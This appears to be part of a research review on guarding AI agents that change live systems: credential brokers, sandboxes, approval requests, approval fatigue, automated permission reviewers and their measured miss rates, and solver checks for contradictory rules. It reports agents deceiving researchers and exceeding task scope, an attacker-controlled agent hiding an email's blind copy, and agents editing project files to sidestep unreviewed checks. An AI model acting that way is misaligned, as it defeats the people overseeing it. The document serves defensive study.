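"No violations" also refers only to the formal rules, which the monitor was there to enforce. If a formal rule didn't match the written policy, an agent could break the policy without the test detecting it. When He and colleagues audited the results, they corrected some badly translated rules and added missing ones. Writing and checking the rules took them a few hours for each set of tasks. A company with many systems would need much longer and have to update the rules whenever a tool changed.

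### A broker that alone holds the credentials

A gate protects a system only if the agent can't go around it, for example with a stray token like the one at PocketOS. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, propose that agents hold no credentials for changing production at all. A broker makes each change, and only with a signed certificate that describes it:

1. The agent proposes a change, such as deleting `staging-14`.
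2. An admission service decides whether to allow it. If so, the service signs a certificate that states the operation, the target, the arguments and how long the approval lasts.
3. The broker checks the signature and that the request matches the certificate. It also checks that the certificate hasn't expired, that nobody has used or revoked it, and that the target hasn't changed since the approval.
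4. The broker obtains a short-lived credential limited to that change, makes the change, and records the result.

Ordinary approvals don't account for later changes to the target, so the broker checks for them. If the service approves the deletion of the volume `staging-14` and someone then connects it to a production system, the broker would refuse to delete it, even though the approval is still genuine.

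He and Yu measured the extra delay on real cloud services. The median was 28.2 milliseconds for a change in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and 136.9 milliseconds for a firewall change in AWS. Neither delay would matter to someone waiting for a server to restart. They also tested the broker with nine kinds of invalid request or fault, 1,000 times each, and it let no unauthorised change through. These results show that the prototype follows its design, but only under attacks chosen by its designers.

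The broker can also help when a request times out and nobody knows whether it took effect. In 25 simulated crashes during or just after a change, the broker used an identifier sent with the request to find out what had happened, and it never made the same change twice. If a provider doesn't support these identifiers, the broker treats the certificate as used and the agent must apply for another.

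The protection disappears if agents keep their old credentials, so an organisation has to find and remove all of those credentials. It also has to configure its systems to reject changes from anyone except the broker and, in emergencies, authorised people. He and Yu admit that this is complex in older systems. In their tests, revoking an approval took up to 5.2 seconds to take effect, more than half the nine seconds in which PocketOS lost its database. If the broker goes down, no agent can change anything, so the invented company's agent would be unable to fix an outage that R2 requires it to fix.

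A broker doesn't judge whether an approved change is wise. The admission service has to do that, and He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, describe how it could. The service gives each proposed change C a risk score:

R(C) = αB(C) + βP(C) + γD(C) + δI(C) + ηU(C)

Here B is how much of the system the change affects, P is the extra privilege it needs, D is how sensitive the data is, I is how hard the change is to reverse, and U is how uncertain the evidence is. The organisation chooses the weights, written as Greek letters. A change with a low score, such as restarting a service that stores no data, needs only an automatic policy check. A firewall change may need several reviewing models and a person. Agents are never allowed to delete audit logs.

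The two researchers tested this service on a single workstation with simulated targets, submitting each of 500 proposed changes five times. In 96.8% of cases, it chose the level of checking that three engineers had recommended. Its rate of unsafe approvals was 0.4%, which a company might accept for restarts but is high for deletions. The broker would carry out an unsafe change that the service had approved, because the certificate would be valid.

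### A sandbox

A sandbox restricts the agent's programs from outside, whichever tool or command the agent uses. If a sandbox hides a file, the agent can't read it with a file-reading tool or print it from the command line. This closes the gap that Zhong and colleagues found most often. At PocketOS, a sandbox that exposed only the files needed for the task would have hidden the token.

A sandbox limits access to files and network connections, but it doesn't interpret the requests sent over those connections. The invented company's agent must be able to contact the cloud provider to delete old staging volumes. A request to delete a production volume goes to the same address, and the sandbox normally can't read either request because both are encrypted. The company would still need a gate, a broker or a narrow credential to allow the staging deletion and block the production one.

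A sandbox is more useful for an agent that writes and tests code than for one whose job is to change a live system, because the coding agent can work on copies and have its changes reviewed before they go live. Neither the Redpanda trial nor the SOTERIA tests compared a sandbox with the other protections, so neither provides a comparable failure rate for sandboxes.

### Would a better-trained model make gates unnecessary?

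More capable models followed rules more reliably in some tests but not in others. This matters because a gate would only add delay and block useful work if a model always followed its instructions. On the airline tasks in He and colleagues' tests, unprotected agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 broke no rules in 82% of tasks, compared with 58% to 64% for three smaller models. On the shop tasks, Opus did no better than the others. More capable models also did not do consistently better in the study of revoked policies, where the model lacked the information it needed to choose correctly.

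A recent case at OpenAI also suggests that progress isn't steady. In September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

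OpenAI found the problem before release, which supports testing models but gives less support for relying on the model alone. Tests can miss rare errors, and an agent on a live system gets many chances to make one. If an agent makes 500 changes a day and oversteps its authority once in every 10,000 changes, it will do so about every 20 days. A gate that refuses all production deletions doesn't depend on an accurate estimate of that rate. It also protects against problems that better training can't fix, such as an attacker taking over the agent's software.

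Better models weaken the case for strict gates on minor actions. If an agent almost never restarts the wrong staging server, a strict rule on restarts will mostly block harmless ones. The company could reasonably remove that rule and keep the one on production deletions. It would still benefit from a careful model, because a gate that permits deletions in staging would let the agent delete `staging-14` even if that server held the only copy of something.

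## When should a person have to approve an action?

R1 requires an engineer to approve every change to production, and the six government agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action. Many organisations, however, now require approval for fewer actions. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten organisations would let an agent change a production environment with nobody checking its work.

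An approval prevents harm only if the dangerous request reaches a person and that person notices what is wrong with it. Requiring approval for more actions makes it more likely that a dangerous request reaches someone, but may make that person less likely to notice the problem. Which actions should require approval therefore depends partly on how people respond to frequent requests.

### What an approval must contain

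Suppose the invented company's agent asks, "May I delete the old test volume?" and an engineer says yes. The volume is `test-import-old`, which belongs to production. The engineer approved a description, and the description was misleading. A more useful request would contain something like this:

- Action: `delete_volume` on `test-import-old`
- Effect: erases a volume that a production server read from this morning
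- Undo: impossible, because no copy exists elsewhere
- Valid for: this one call, within the next 10 minutes

Software outside the agent should write the approval request, using the tool call itself and facts it has looked up. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) shows why, using the example of an agent that has to email a report to the user's boss. An attacker controls the agent, which adds a blind copy to another address and leaves this out of its description. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All 15 approved the email when they saw the agent's description, and all 15 refused when they saw a card that trusted software had built from the call. Across a larger set of attacks, the card raised the share that the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test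 materials. The study had no human approvers, so it doesn't show how much the card would help an engineer.

The system must also run exactly what the person approved. European payment rules already require this for remote payments. The code a customer enters is tied to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates it. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies the idea to agents that use web pages. Software records the approved values and compares them with the outgoing request at the moment of sending. If they differ, it cancels the action and asks for approval again. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test for this protection in eight agent systems, and in four of them something could change the action after approval. They also argue that an approval should expire and work only once, as the certificates in He and Yu's broker do.

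An approver who sees only the exact command may not be able to tell what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete old build files and rebuild. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so it could remove only the build files in one project and the source code and its history in another.

A system called Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what changes, and shows a short report to a reviewing model. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Researchers tested it on 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, each paired with a harmless task that used the same command. When the reviewer saw only the conversation, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. When it also saw the report, 7.8%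 of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones.

Caper can't try out every action first, because restoring the workspace doesn't undo a change to an outside service. For example, the invented company couldn't test the deletion of a cloud volume this way, so its gate would have to predict the effect by looking up which server uses the volume and where any copies are.

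### What should trigger a question

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 systems that pause for approval and found that most ask about individual commands or calls. This approach is simple to build but produces many approval requests. A company can instead require approval based on an action's impact, whether anyone can reverse it, or how sure the software is about what it will do.

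| Trigger | A rule for the invented company | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Ask before changing anything that customers use | A staging volume that holds the only copy of something |
| Reversibility | Ask before deleting a volume that has no copy elsewhere | An outage that ends after an hour but still costs customers |
| Uncertainty | Ask when the gate can't establish which environment a volume belongs to | A wrong answer that the gate treats as certain |

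R1 is a crude impact rule because it covers both a two-second change to a log setting and the deletion of the customer database. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a rule based on effect. OpenAI says Codex always requires approval for an app's tool call if the tool is labelled as destructive. This works as long as the tool's developer labelled it correctly.

Asking for approval when software is uncertain catches a mistake only if the software's confidence is low when it makes one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) presents a program in which a language model sorts tools by their consequences, such as deleting or spending. The program asks the user if the model's confidence is below 0.6, which happened for only 3 of 120 tools. In a simulation where users had banned a whole category, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in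 it. Sending the uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11% but raised needless interruptions from 4% to 7%. The model made most of its errors with high confidence, so no rule based on uncertainty would have caught them.

### An experiment with 113 people

The same paper reports an August 2026 experiment that compared three ways of making permission decisions. Yan recruited adults in the United States who didn't work in the software industry, and 113 remained after exclusions under criteria set in advance.

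They all supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions, permanently deleting an old timesheet and buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Yan calls these seven "overreach".

One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model had sorted the actions in advance into those that could run and those that needed the participant's approval. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Members of the last group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

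| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Questions per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. Their adjusted blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than the automated group's (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the necessary actions.

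Much of this is due to the rules participants wrote. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rules, 16 were "never" rules and 10 were "allow" rules. This group faced 245 overreaching actions, of which 148 ran. The user had personally approved 133 of those, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules. The software followed the rules correctly, but most of the rules only postponed the decision, and participants usually approved the action when asked.

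It isn't clear why they said yes more often than the other groups. Part of the gap in approval rates arises because people who had chosen "never" for private information no longer saw those requests. This can't explain the gap in overall protection, which includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment didn't test this, but participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

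The percentages may not apply to infrastructure, because the participants weren't software professionals, the tasks were everyday ones, and nobody could lose real money or data. An engineer who will have to repair the database may read a deletion request more carefully. The session also lasted only about 11 minutes. An action counted as "overreach" if the task hadn't called for it, even if it was harmless, and some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the random assignment had finished, although the result was similar without them.

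The problem with "ask" rules probably carries over, because it doesn't depend on the participants' jobs. R1 is an ask rule, so it doesn't settle whether the agent may delete a production volume. If the company can't think of a good reason for its agent to do that, a deny rule would be safer. In the experiment, every action that involved private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked only overreach, but 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask".

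### How often people catch a dangerous request

Computer professionals can also miss obvious dangers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They refused the command 13.6% of the time.

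The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue. But even fresh testers missed about five out of six, so asking fewer questions would not have fixed most of the failure. The testers were working in an environment set up for the study, with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces human review. Engineers guarding their own servers could catch a good deal more, but the study gives no reason to assume that they would catch close to 100%.

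Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what fatigue does to a system that relies on one reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews that the person can do before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, half of the dangerous ones at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards. On a set of 125 deliberately difficult actions, asking about all of them let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Asking about the riskiest 64% let 42% through. The formula assumes that people tire in this way, so the simulation shows what follows from fatigue and not how strong it is.

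An agent can make matters worse by repeatedly asking for approval. Kodathala and colleagues could check whether seven agent systems limited the number of approval requests per run, and none of them did.

### Fewer questions can stop more harm

A calculation with invented figures shows what a company gains and loses by asking for approval less often. Suppose its agent proposes 2,000 actions a month, 10 of which are harmful. The number of harmful actions stopped is the number of those 10 that a person reviews, multiplied by the share that the person catches.

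| Invented rule | Requests a month | Harmful ones among them | Share caught | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 2,000 | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Ask only about irreversible actions | 100 | 8 | 80% | 6.4 |

The second rule prevents more harm with one-twentieth as many approval requests, although two harmful but reversible actions run without anyone reviewing them.

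This result assumes that people catch twice the share of harmful actions when they have fewer requests to read. If the catch rate stayed at 40%, the second rule would stop only 3.2 harmful actions, fewer than asking about every action would. The second rule stops more only if the catch rate is above 50% and most of the harmful actions are irreversible.

The evidence for that assumption is mixed. In Yan's experiment, people who answered 10 questions blocked no more overreach than people who answered 18, though 18 is probably too few to tire anyone. Anthropic's testers, however, did better when fresh. Reviewers of all 2,000 actions would stop 0.5 harmful actions if they performed like the tired testers (5%), while reviewers of the 100 would stop about 1.4 if they performed like the fresh ones (17%). The narrower rule does better, but a company that relied on it alone would let more than eight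 out of ten harmful actions through.

A company can measure how many errors its own reviewers catch by planting known ones, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. The invented company could occasionally show its engineers a fake request to delete a production volume, with the gate set so that approving it deletes nothing.

The share of requests that people approve is a poor guide to how much freedom an agent should have, because it is high both when the agent makes good proposals and when nobody reads them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a practitioner's suggestion that an agent can have more freedom once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports the figure. It recommends keeping a separate record for each kind of action. The agent shouldn't get more freedom if approvals rise but staff also have to reverse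 more changes later.

### Automated review in current coding agents

A model doesn't get tired, and leading coding agents now use one to answer many of the questions that once went to the user. Claude Code's version is called auto mode. It became the default on several plans in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later releases start in it on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works:

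1. Actions that only read files, and edits to files inside the project, run without review.
2. For other actions, such as shell commands, a model makes a quick decision and is told to block when in doubt.
3. If it flags the action, the model considers it again, this time reasoning before it decides.
4. If it still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. It doesn't receive the tools' output either, because attackers can hide instructions there.

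Codex has a similar feature. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent works in a sandbox and the reviewer considers only requests to go beyond it. Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, Codex's sees tool output and can look things up for itself. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that it reduced stops for human approval roughly 200-fold inside OpenAI.

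Two independent studies tested such reviewers with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, and delete stored files and branches of code. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) introduced the benchmark and used it to test Claude Code. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) later used it to test newer versions of three products. Many of the requests are deliberately vague. For example, a user might ask the agent to clear out old files for a range of projects without mentioning that some belong to a colleague.

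| Product and test | Tested by | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, actions from real use | Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% |
| Codex, real requests and artificial harmful ones | OpenAI | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Code, AmPermBench | Ji and colleagues | 81% | 20% |
| Claude Code, AmPermBench, newer version | Yang and colleagues | 54% | 37% |
| Qwen Code, AmPermBench | Yang and colleagues | 80% | 31% |
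| Codex, AmPermBench | Yang and colleagues | 93% | 10% |

The developers' figures and the independent ones are compatible. Ji and colleagues describe their evaluation as a stress test that places permitted and forbidden targets side by side, whereas Anthropic measured accidents in ordinary work. Anthropic's 17% is also fairly imprecise because it comes from only 52 harmful actions.

Part of the 81% comes from actions that no model reviewed. When the expected command was missing, the agent often edited a project file to get the same result, and auto mode allows such edits without review. The model missed 70.3% of the actions it did review.

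The larger problem was missing information. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. Stronger reviewing models didn't consistently help. Stating the permitted scope in the request, such as "only files owned by alex", reduced the reviewers' miss rates on the same actions from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with these statements, they attempted nothing unauthorised in 384 runs. However, the researchers wrote the statements from the answer key, so a busy engineer's instructions might be less complete.

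Clear instructions didn't prevent every error by Codex's reviewer. In one run where the instructions stated the scope, it rated 76 of 84 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of those 76 anyway, usually because the damage looked limited or reversible. A policy gate with a deny rule blocks the actions it covers even when the damage looks limited or reversible.

In Anthropic's study, where the danger was plain from the command, auto mode blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. The testers caught only six that it had allowed, so adding their judgement would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. A person's review adds more when the decision depends on something nobody wrote down, such as whose data is on a volume. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production. For the invented company, this supports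 letting a model review staging work and asking an engineer, preferably one who knows the system, about irreversible production changes.

### When nobody answers in time

Silence shouldn't count as approval of an irreversible action. If the engineer doesn't respond to a request to delete a volume, the request should expire and the volume should stay, even though the company pays for a little more storage. If the engineer approves the deletion the next morning, the gate should check the volume again before deleting it, as He and Yu's broker would.

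The agent also needs to know whether its request was refused or nobody answered. When the automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex refuses an action, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result by another route. When the reviewer times out, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. An agent that confuses the two might abandon a necessary repair, or treat a refusal as a reason to keep asking.

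Products differ in what they do when no one is available to approve an action. Claude Code's auto mode asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running with no user to ask, Anthropic says it ends the process. This is reasonable for a coding job but would work poorly during an outage.

For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. The invented company could use one before restoring a recent change to a staging setting, but not before deletions, because a sleeping engineer would miss the chance to object.

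A production restart at 3 a.m. is harder because waiting also does harm. The company could have the agent page a second engineer after five minutes. It could also approve in advance at most one restart a night of a named service, on the condition that the service has failed its health checks and neither engineer has replied after ten minutes. An engineer would then have made the decision during the day, with time to consider what a restart might interrupt. The company would have to add this arrangement to both R1 and R2.

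## How are contradictions and unworkable rules found?

The agent can't always obey both R1 and R2. If production goes down and no engineer answers, R2 requires a restart within 15 minutes and R1 forbids it. A careful reader can spot this conflict in a list of six rules. Other faults in the list are harder to see, and an organisation with hundreds of rules needs software to look for them.

### Three faults in the example rulebook

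A contradiction occurs when a duty conflicts with a prohibition, so the agent breaks a rule whatever it does. R1 and R2 contradict each other in the outage above. R3, R4 and R5 do so when storage reaches 92%, because R5 then requires the agent to delete old staging volumes, R3 requires a snapshot of each one first, and R4 forbids creating anything new, including snapshots.

One rule can also block a step that another rule requires. R1 allows a change to production once an engineer approves it, and the agent's only way to ask is `page_engineer`. No rule mentions that tool, so R6 blocks it. The agent can comply with both rules by leaving production alone, so they don't contradict each other, but it can never ask for the approval that R1 requires. Blocking `page_engineer` also makes the clash between R1 and R2 much more common, because even if an engineer is awake and at work, the agent can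 restart the service only if that engineer happens to notice the outage and approves unprompted. Read strictly, R6 also blocks `list_volumes`, so the agent couldn't find out which volumes R5 covers.

The remaining fault is a rule that can never apply. An engineer who notices the storage problem might add a rule that allows snapshots when storage is over 90% full. If deny beats allow, R4 still blocks those snapshots and the new rule has no effect. A prohibition that never applies is more dangerous, because people assume it protects them and see no sign of the fault until the harmful action happens.

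### How a solver shows that no plan works

A solver is a program that takes a set of logical conditions and either finds values that make all of them true or proves that no such values exist. The company can use one to check R3, R4 and R5 for a single volume, `staging-14`, which has no snapshot yet. Four statements can each be true or false:

- H: storage is over 90% full
- O: nobody has used the volume for 30 days
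- S: the agent snapshots the volume
- D: the agent deletes the volume, after any snapshot

The rules then become:

R3: D → S

R4: H → ¬S

R5: (H ∧ O) → D

The arrow means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Storage is at 92% and nobody has used the volume for 45 days, so H and O are true. The company asks the solver for values of S and D that satisfy all three rules. R5 makes D true, R3 then makes S true, and R4 makes S false. S can't be both, so the solver finds no such values. The agent has only four options, so a person can check this by hand.

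| What the agent does | Rules it breaks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | R5 |
| Snapshots the volume but keeps it | R4 and R5 |
| Deletes the volume without a snapshot | R3 |
| Snapshots the volume, then deletes it | R4 |

The company has to word its question carefully. If it leaves the level of storage open and asks for any state and action that satisfy the rules, the solver will find an easy case, such as doing nothing when storage is at 60%. To search for trouble, it has to ask for a state in which every action breaks a rule:

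∃ state ∀ action: ¬(R3 ∧ R4 ∧ R5)

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The solver returns the state in which storage is over 90% full and the volume is old.

Any two of these three rules can be followed together. Without R3, the agent could delete the volume without keeping a copy. Without R4, it could take a snapshot and then delete the volume, and without R5, it could comply by doing nothing. Software that compares rules two at a time, as several of the tools described below do, would therefore miss the conflict among all three.

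The same model can help find a repair. Let E mean that an up-to-date snapshot already exists, and suppose R3 becomes D → (S ∨ E), where ∨ means "or". The solver now finds a plan at 92%, which is to delete a volume that already has a snapshot. The company could therefore have the agent snapshot idle staging volumes while there is still room.

### Why the strictest rule can't settle everything

Many policy gates apply the most restrictive rule, as in Millstone and colleagues' method for combining permissions. This resolves conflicts between a permit and a deny because a permission doesn't oblige the agent to act. If one rule permits deleting a volume and another forbids it, an agent that leaves the volume alone complies with both.

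The gate can't resolve a conflict between a duty and a prohibition. If it blocks a restart during an outage, the agent obeys the prohibition (R1) but breaks the duty (R2). The log shows only that the gate refused a forbidden call, which looks like a success. In practice, every prohibition overrides every duty under this policy. That suits deletions, where a delay usually does little harm, but it is a poor choice for restarts when customers can't use the service.

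A company can rank its rules in other ways, though none of them settles both contradictions well.

| What wins | R1 and R2 in an outage | R3, R4 and R5 at 92% storage |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions over duties | No restart | No deletion, so storage keeps filling |
| The more specific rule | Restart, because R2 covers one action in one situation | No answer, because none of the three is a special case of another |
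| The newer rule | Whichever the company wrote last | Whichever the company wrote last |
| The rule with the more important purpose | Unclear, because R1 helps to protect both data and service | No deletion without a copy, but no choice between R4 and R5, which both serve the budget |
| A person's decision | Works only if someone answers | Works if storage can wait until morning |

The company could also rank all its rules in a fixed order, as Smith and Pai partly do when they put management access above everything else. If R4 came last, the agent would take the snapshot and then delete the volume, provided the snapshot fitted in the remaining space. But an order that works in one situation can fail in another. Putting R2 above R1 would let the agent restart production in any outage, even if a restart would interrupt a half-finished repair.

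It is better to fix a known contradiction by writing an exception and to keep the ranking for cases nobody foresaw. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to permissions, using a system that turns written requirements into access rules. When one sentence in the requirements allows a request that another denies, the system sends the conflict back for review, even though the rule language would let the denial win automatically. The reviewer can then decide whether the organisation wanted the denial to win.

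### NOMOS: checking rules that a model has extracted

Language models can turn a written policy into rules for a gate, but they can also add faults that the policy never had. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often this happens. Their system has four passes:

1. PARSE splits the policy into clauses and records where each one came from.
2. EXTRACT asks a language model to turn each clause into candidate rules. The model chooses conditions from a fixed list and does the whole job five times, because its answers vary.
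3. RESOLVE checks each candidate against the available tools, then repairs or rejects faulty ones. A majority vote across the five attempts removes candidates that appeared too rarely.
4. MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

Only EXTRACT uses a language model. For RESOLVE, people prepare two tables in advance. One lists the tools that can satisfy each condition, and the other lists the arguments that each condition reads. The checks then only compare sets of names, so they take milliseconds and don't need a solver.

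One retail policy required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could get past that point. RESOLVE repairs such a rule by removing the tools that can satisfy its condition (E) from the set of tools it blocks (T), which leaves T \ E. The repaired rule still protects the customer's orders but lets the agent use the two lookup tools.

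Yu and colleagues applied NOMOS to the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service conversations. RESOLVE found faults in 29 of 79 airline candidates (37%) and 7 of 53 retail candidates (13%).

| Fault | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers every tool and RESOLVE can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| The condition reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
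| No available tool can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule demands confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy its condition | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

These counts include repeated versions of the same rule from the five attempts, so the number of distinct mistakes is smaller. After the checks and the vote, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. To see what the checks contributed, the researchers used a separate set of candidates with all the checks turned off. Of the resulting rules, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

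Rules extracted by a stronger model still needed checking. When a leading commercial model extracted the airline rules, one rule required authentication before any of the 14 tools could run, but the airline had no authentication tool.

A rule can also fail to apply because it checks an argument that a tool doesn't have. The researchers ran further tests on AgentDojo, the set of tasks with hidden attacks that Shi and colleagues used for Progent. In its simulated version of Slack, a workplace messaging service, one rule was meant to stop the agent from contacting or adding people whom the user hadn't named. The rule checked an argument called `recipient`, but most of the tools it covered had no such argument, so it never blocked calls to them. Fifteen of 105 attacks succeeded because of this mismatch. After an extra check found and repaired it, no attacks succeeded, but the share of legitimate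 tasks that agents completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many of the legitimate tasks involved people or links that the agent found by reading messages, and the repaired rule blocked those too.

NOMOS checks each rule separately for deadlocks. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that two rules can each pass this check and still deadlock together, as R1 and R6 do. A check of the whole rulebook could start with a list of the tools that the agent may use immediately, add any tool whose conditions those tools can satisfy, and repeat until the list stops growing. For the invented company, `page_engineer` is never added to the list, so no tool that changes production is added either.

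Automatic repairs can also weaken a rulebook. If two rules in a τ²-bench file require contradictory states before the same tool may run, the gate removes that tool from both rules when it loads the file. This prevents a deadlock, but neither rule then covers the tool, so somebody should read the repair report before the rules go live.

### A rule that refused 95.9% of legitimate calls

Some rules pass every structural check but have the wrong meaning. A telecom policy in τ²-bench required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

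NOMOS found the mistake by replaying the rules over recorded conversations in which an agent had worked without a gate. In the conversations where the agent completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests (95.9%). NOMOS flags a rule for a particular tool if it would refuse at least 90% of such calls. The same rule covered a tool for restoring a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls, so the researchers could remove the rule from the payment tool and keep it on the other.

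The replay flagged nothing in the airline and retail rules. One airline rule, which required a new confirmation for each change, came close to being flagged because it blocked five of six bookings. In live use, an agent could ask the customer again and continue, but a recording can't show this. Some of the blocked bookings may also have broken the airline's policy, even though the agent completed its task.

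An infrastructure team could use the same method if it had logs of earlier work, which a new agent does not have. Such logs contain many routine restarts and few serious outages, so the team would learn little from replaying them about R1 and R2 at 3 a.m.

### How much NOMOS reduced violations

Yu and colleagues then ran live agents with and without the gate, using Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open-weight model. They measured violations with separate hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop, because measuring with the gate's own rules would have made the gate look perfect.

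| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the agent made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke a rule | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Many of the violations without the gate were changes that the customer hadn't confirmed individually. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the violation rates without the gate fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop. The gate still reduces these rates to 2.6% and 5.3%. The airline agent also made far fewer changes with the gate, but it didn't complete fewer tasks. The difference in completed tasks wasn't statistically significant for either the airline or the shop, although the airline agent became significantly more likely to succeed at the same task two, three or four times in a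 row.

Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 broke two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules, and checking existing rules can't reveal that one is missing.

These figures all come from customer-service tasks, and none of the researchers' tests involved servers or live databases. The difference matters most for confirmations, which caused most of the gate's refusals. A customer is present during a service conversation and can answer at once, whereas the invented company's agent may be working while everyone is asleep. NOMOS also cannot express a duty. Its rules either forbid a call or set a condition for it, so R2 and R5 would be left out.

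### VEPA: checking a new rule against the old ones

A sound rulebook can develop a conflict when somebody adds a rule. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, built a system that learns new rules while an agent is in use and checks each update for overlaps. Every rule has a condition and a decision, either "allow" or "refuse". Its scope is the set of events that meet the condition. Two rules r and r′ conflict if:

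decision(r) ≠ decision(r′) and scope(r) ∩ scope(r′) ≠ ∅

Two rules contradict each other when their decisions differ and at least one event falls within both scopes. Suppose the invented company forbids deletions in production, and an engineer adds a rule that allows the agent to delete any volume with "test" in its name. The check would reject the update and return an example that both rules cover, such as deleting `test-import-old` in production. The engineer could then limit the new rule to staging.

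A gate that lets deny rules override allow rules would accept both rules and block the deletion. That is safe, but the engineer might not learn that the new rule also applies to production. VEPA's stricter standard reveals the overlap, but it requires people to write every exception into a rule's conditions.

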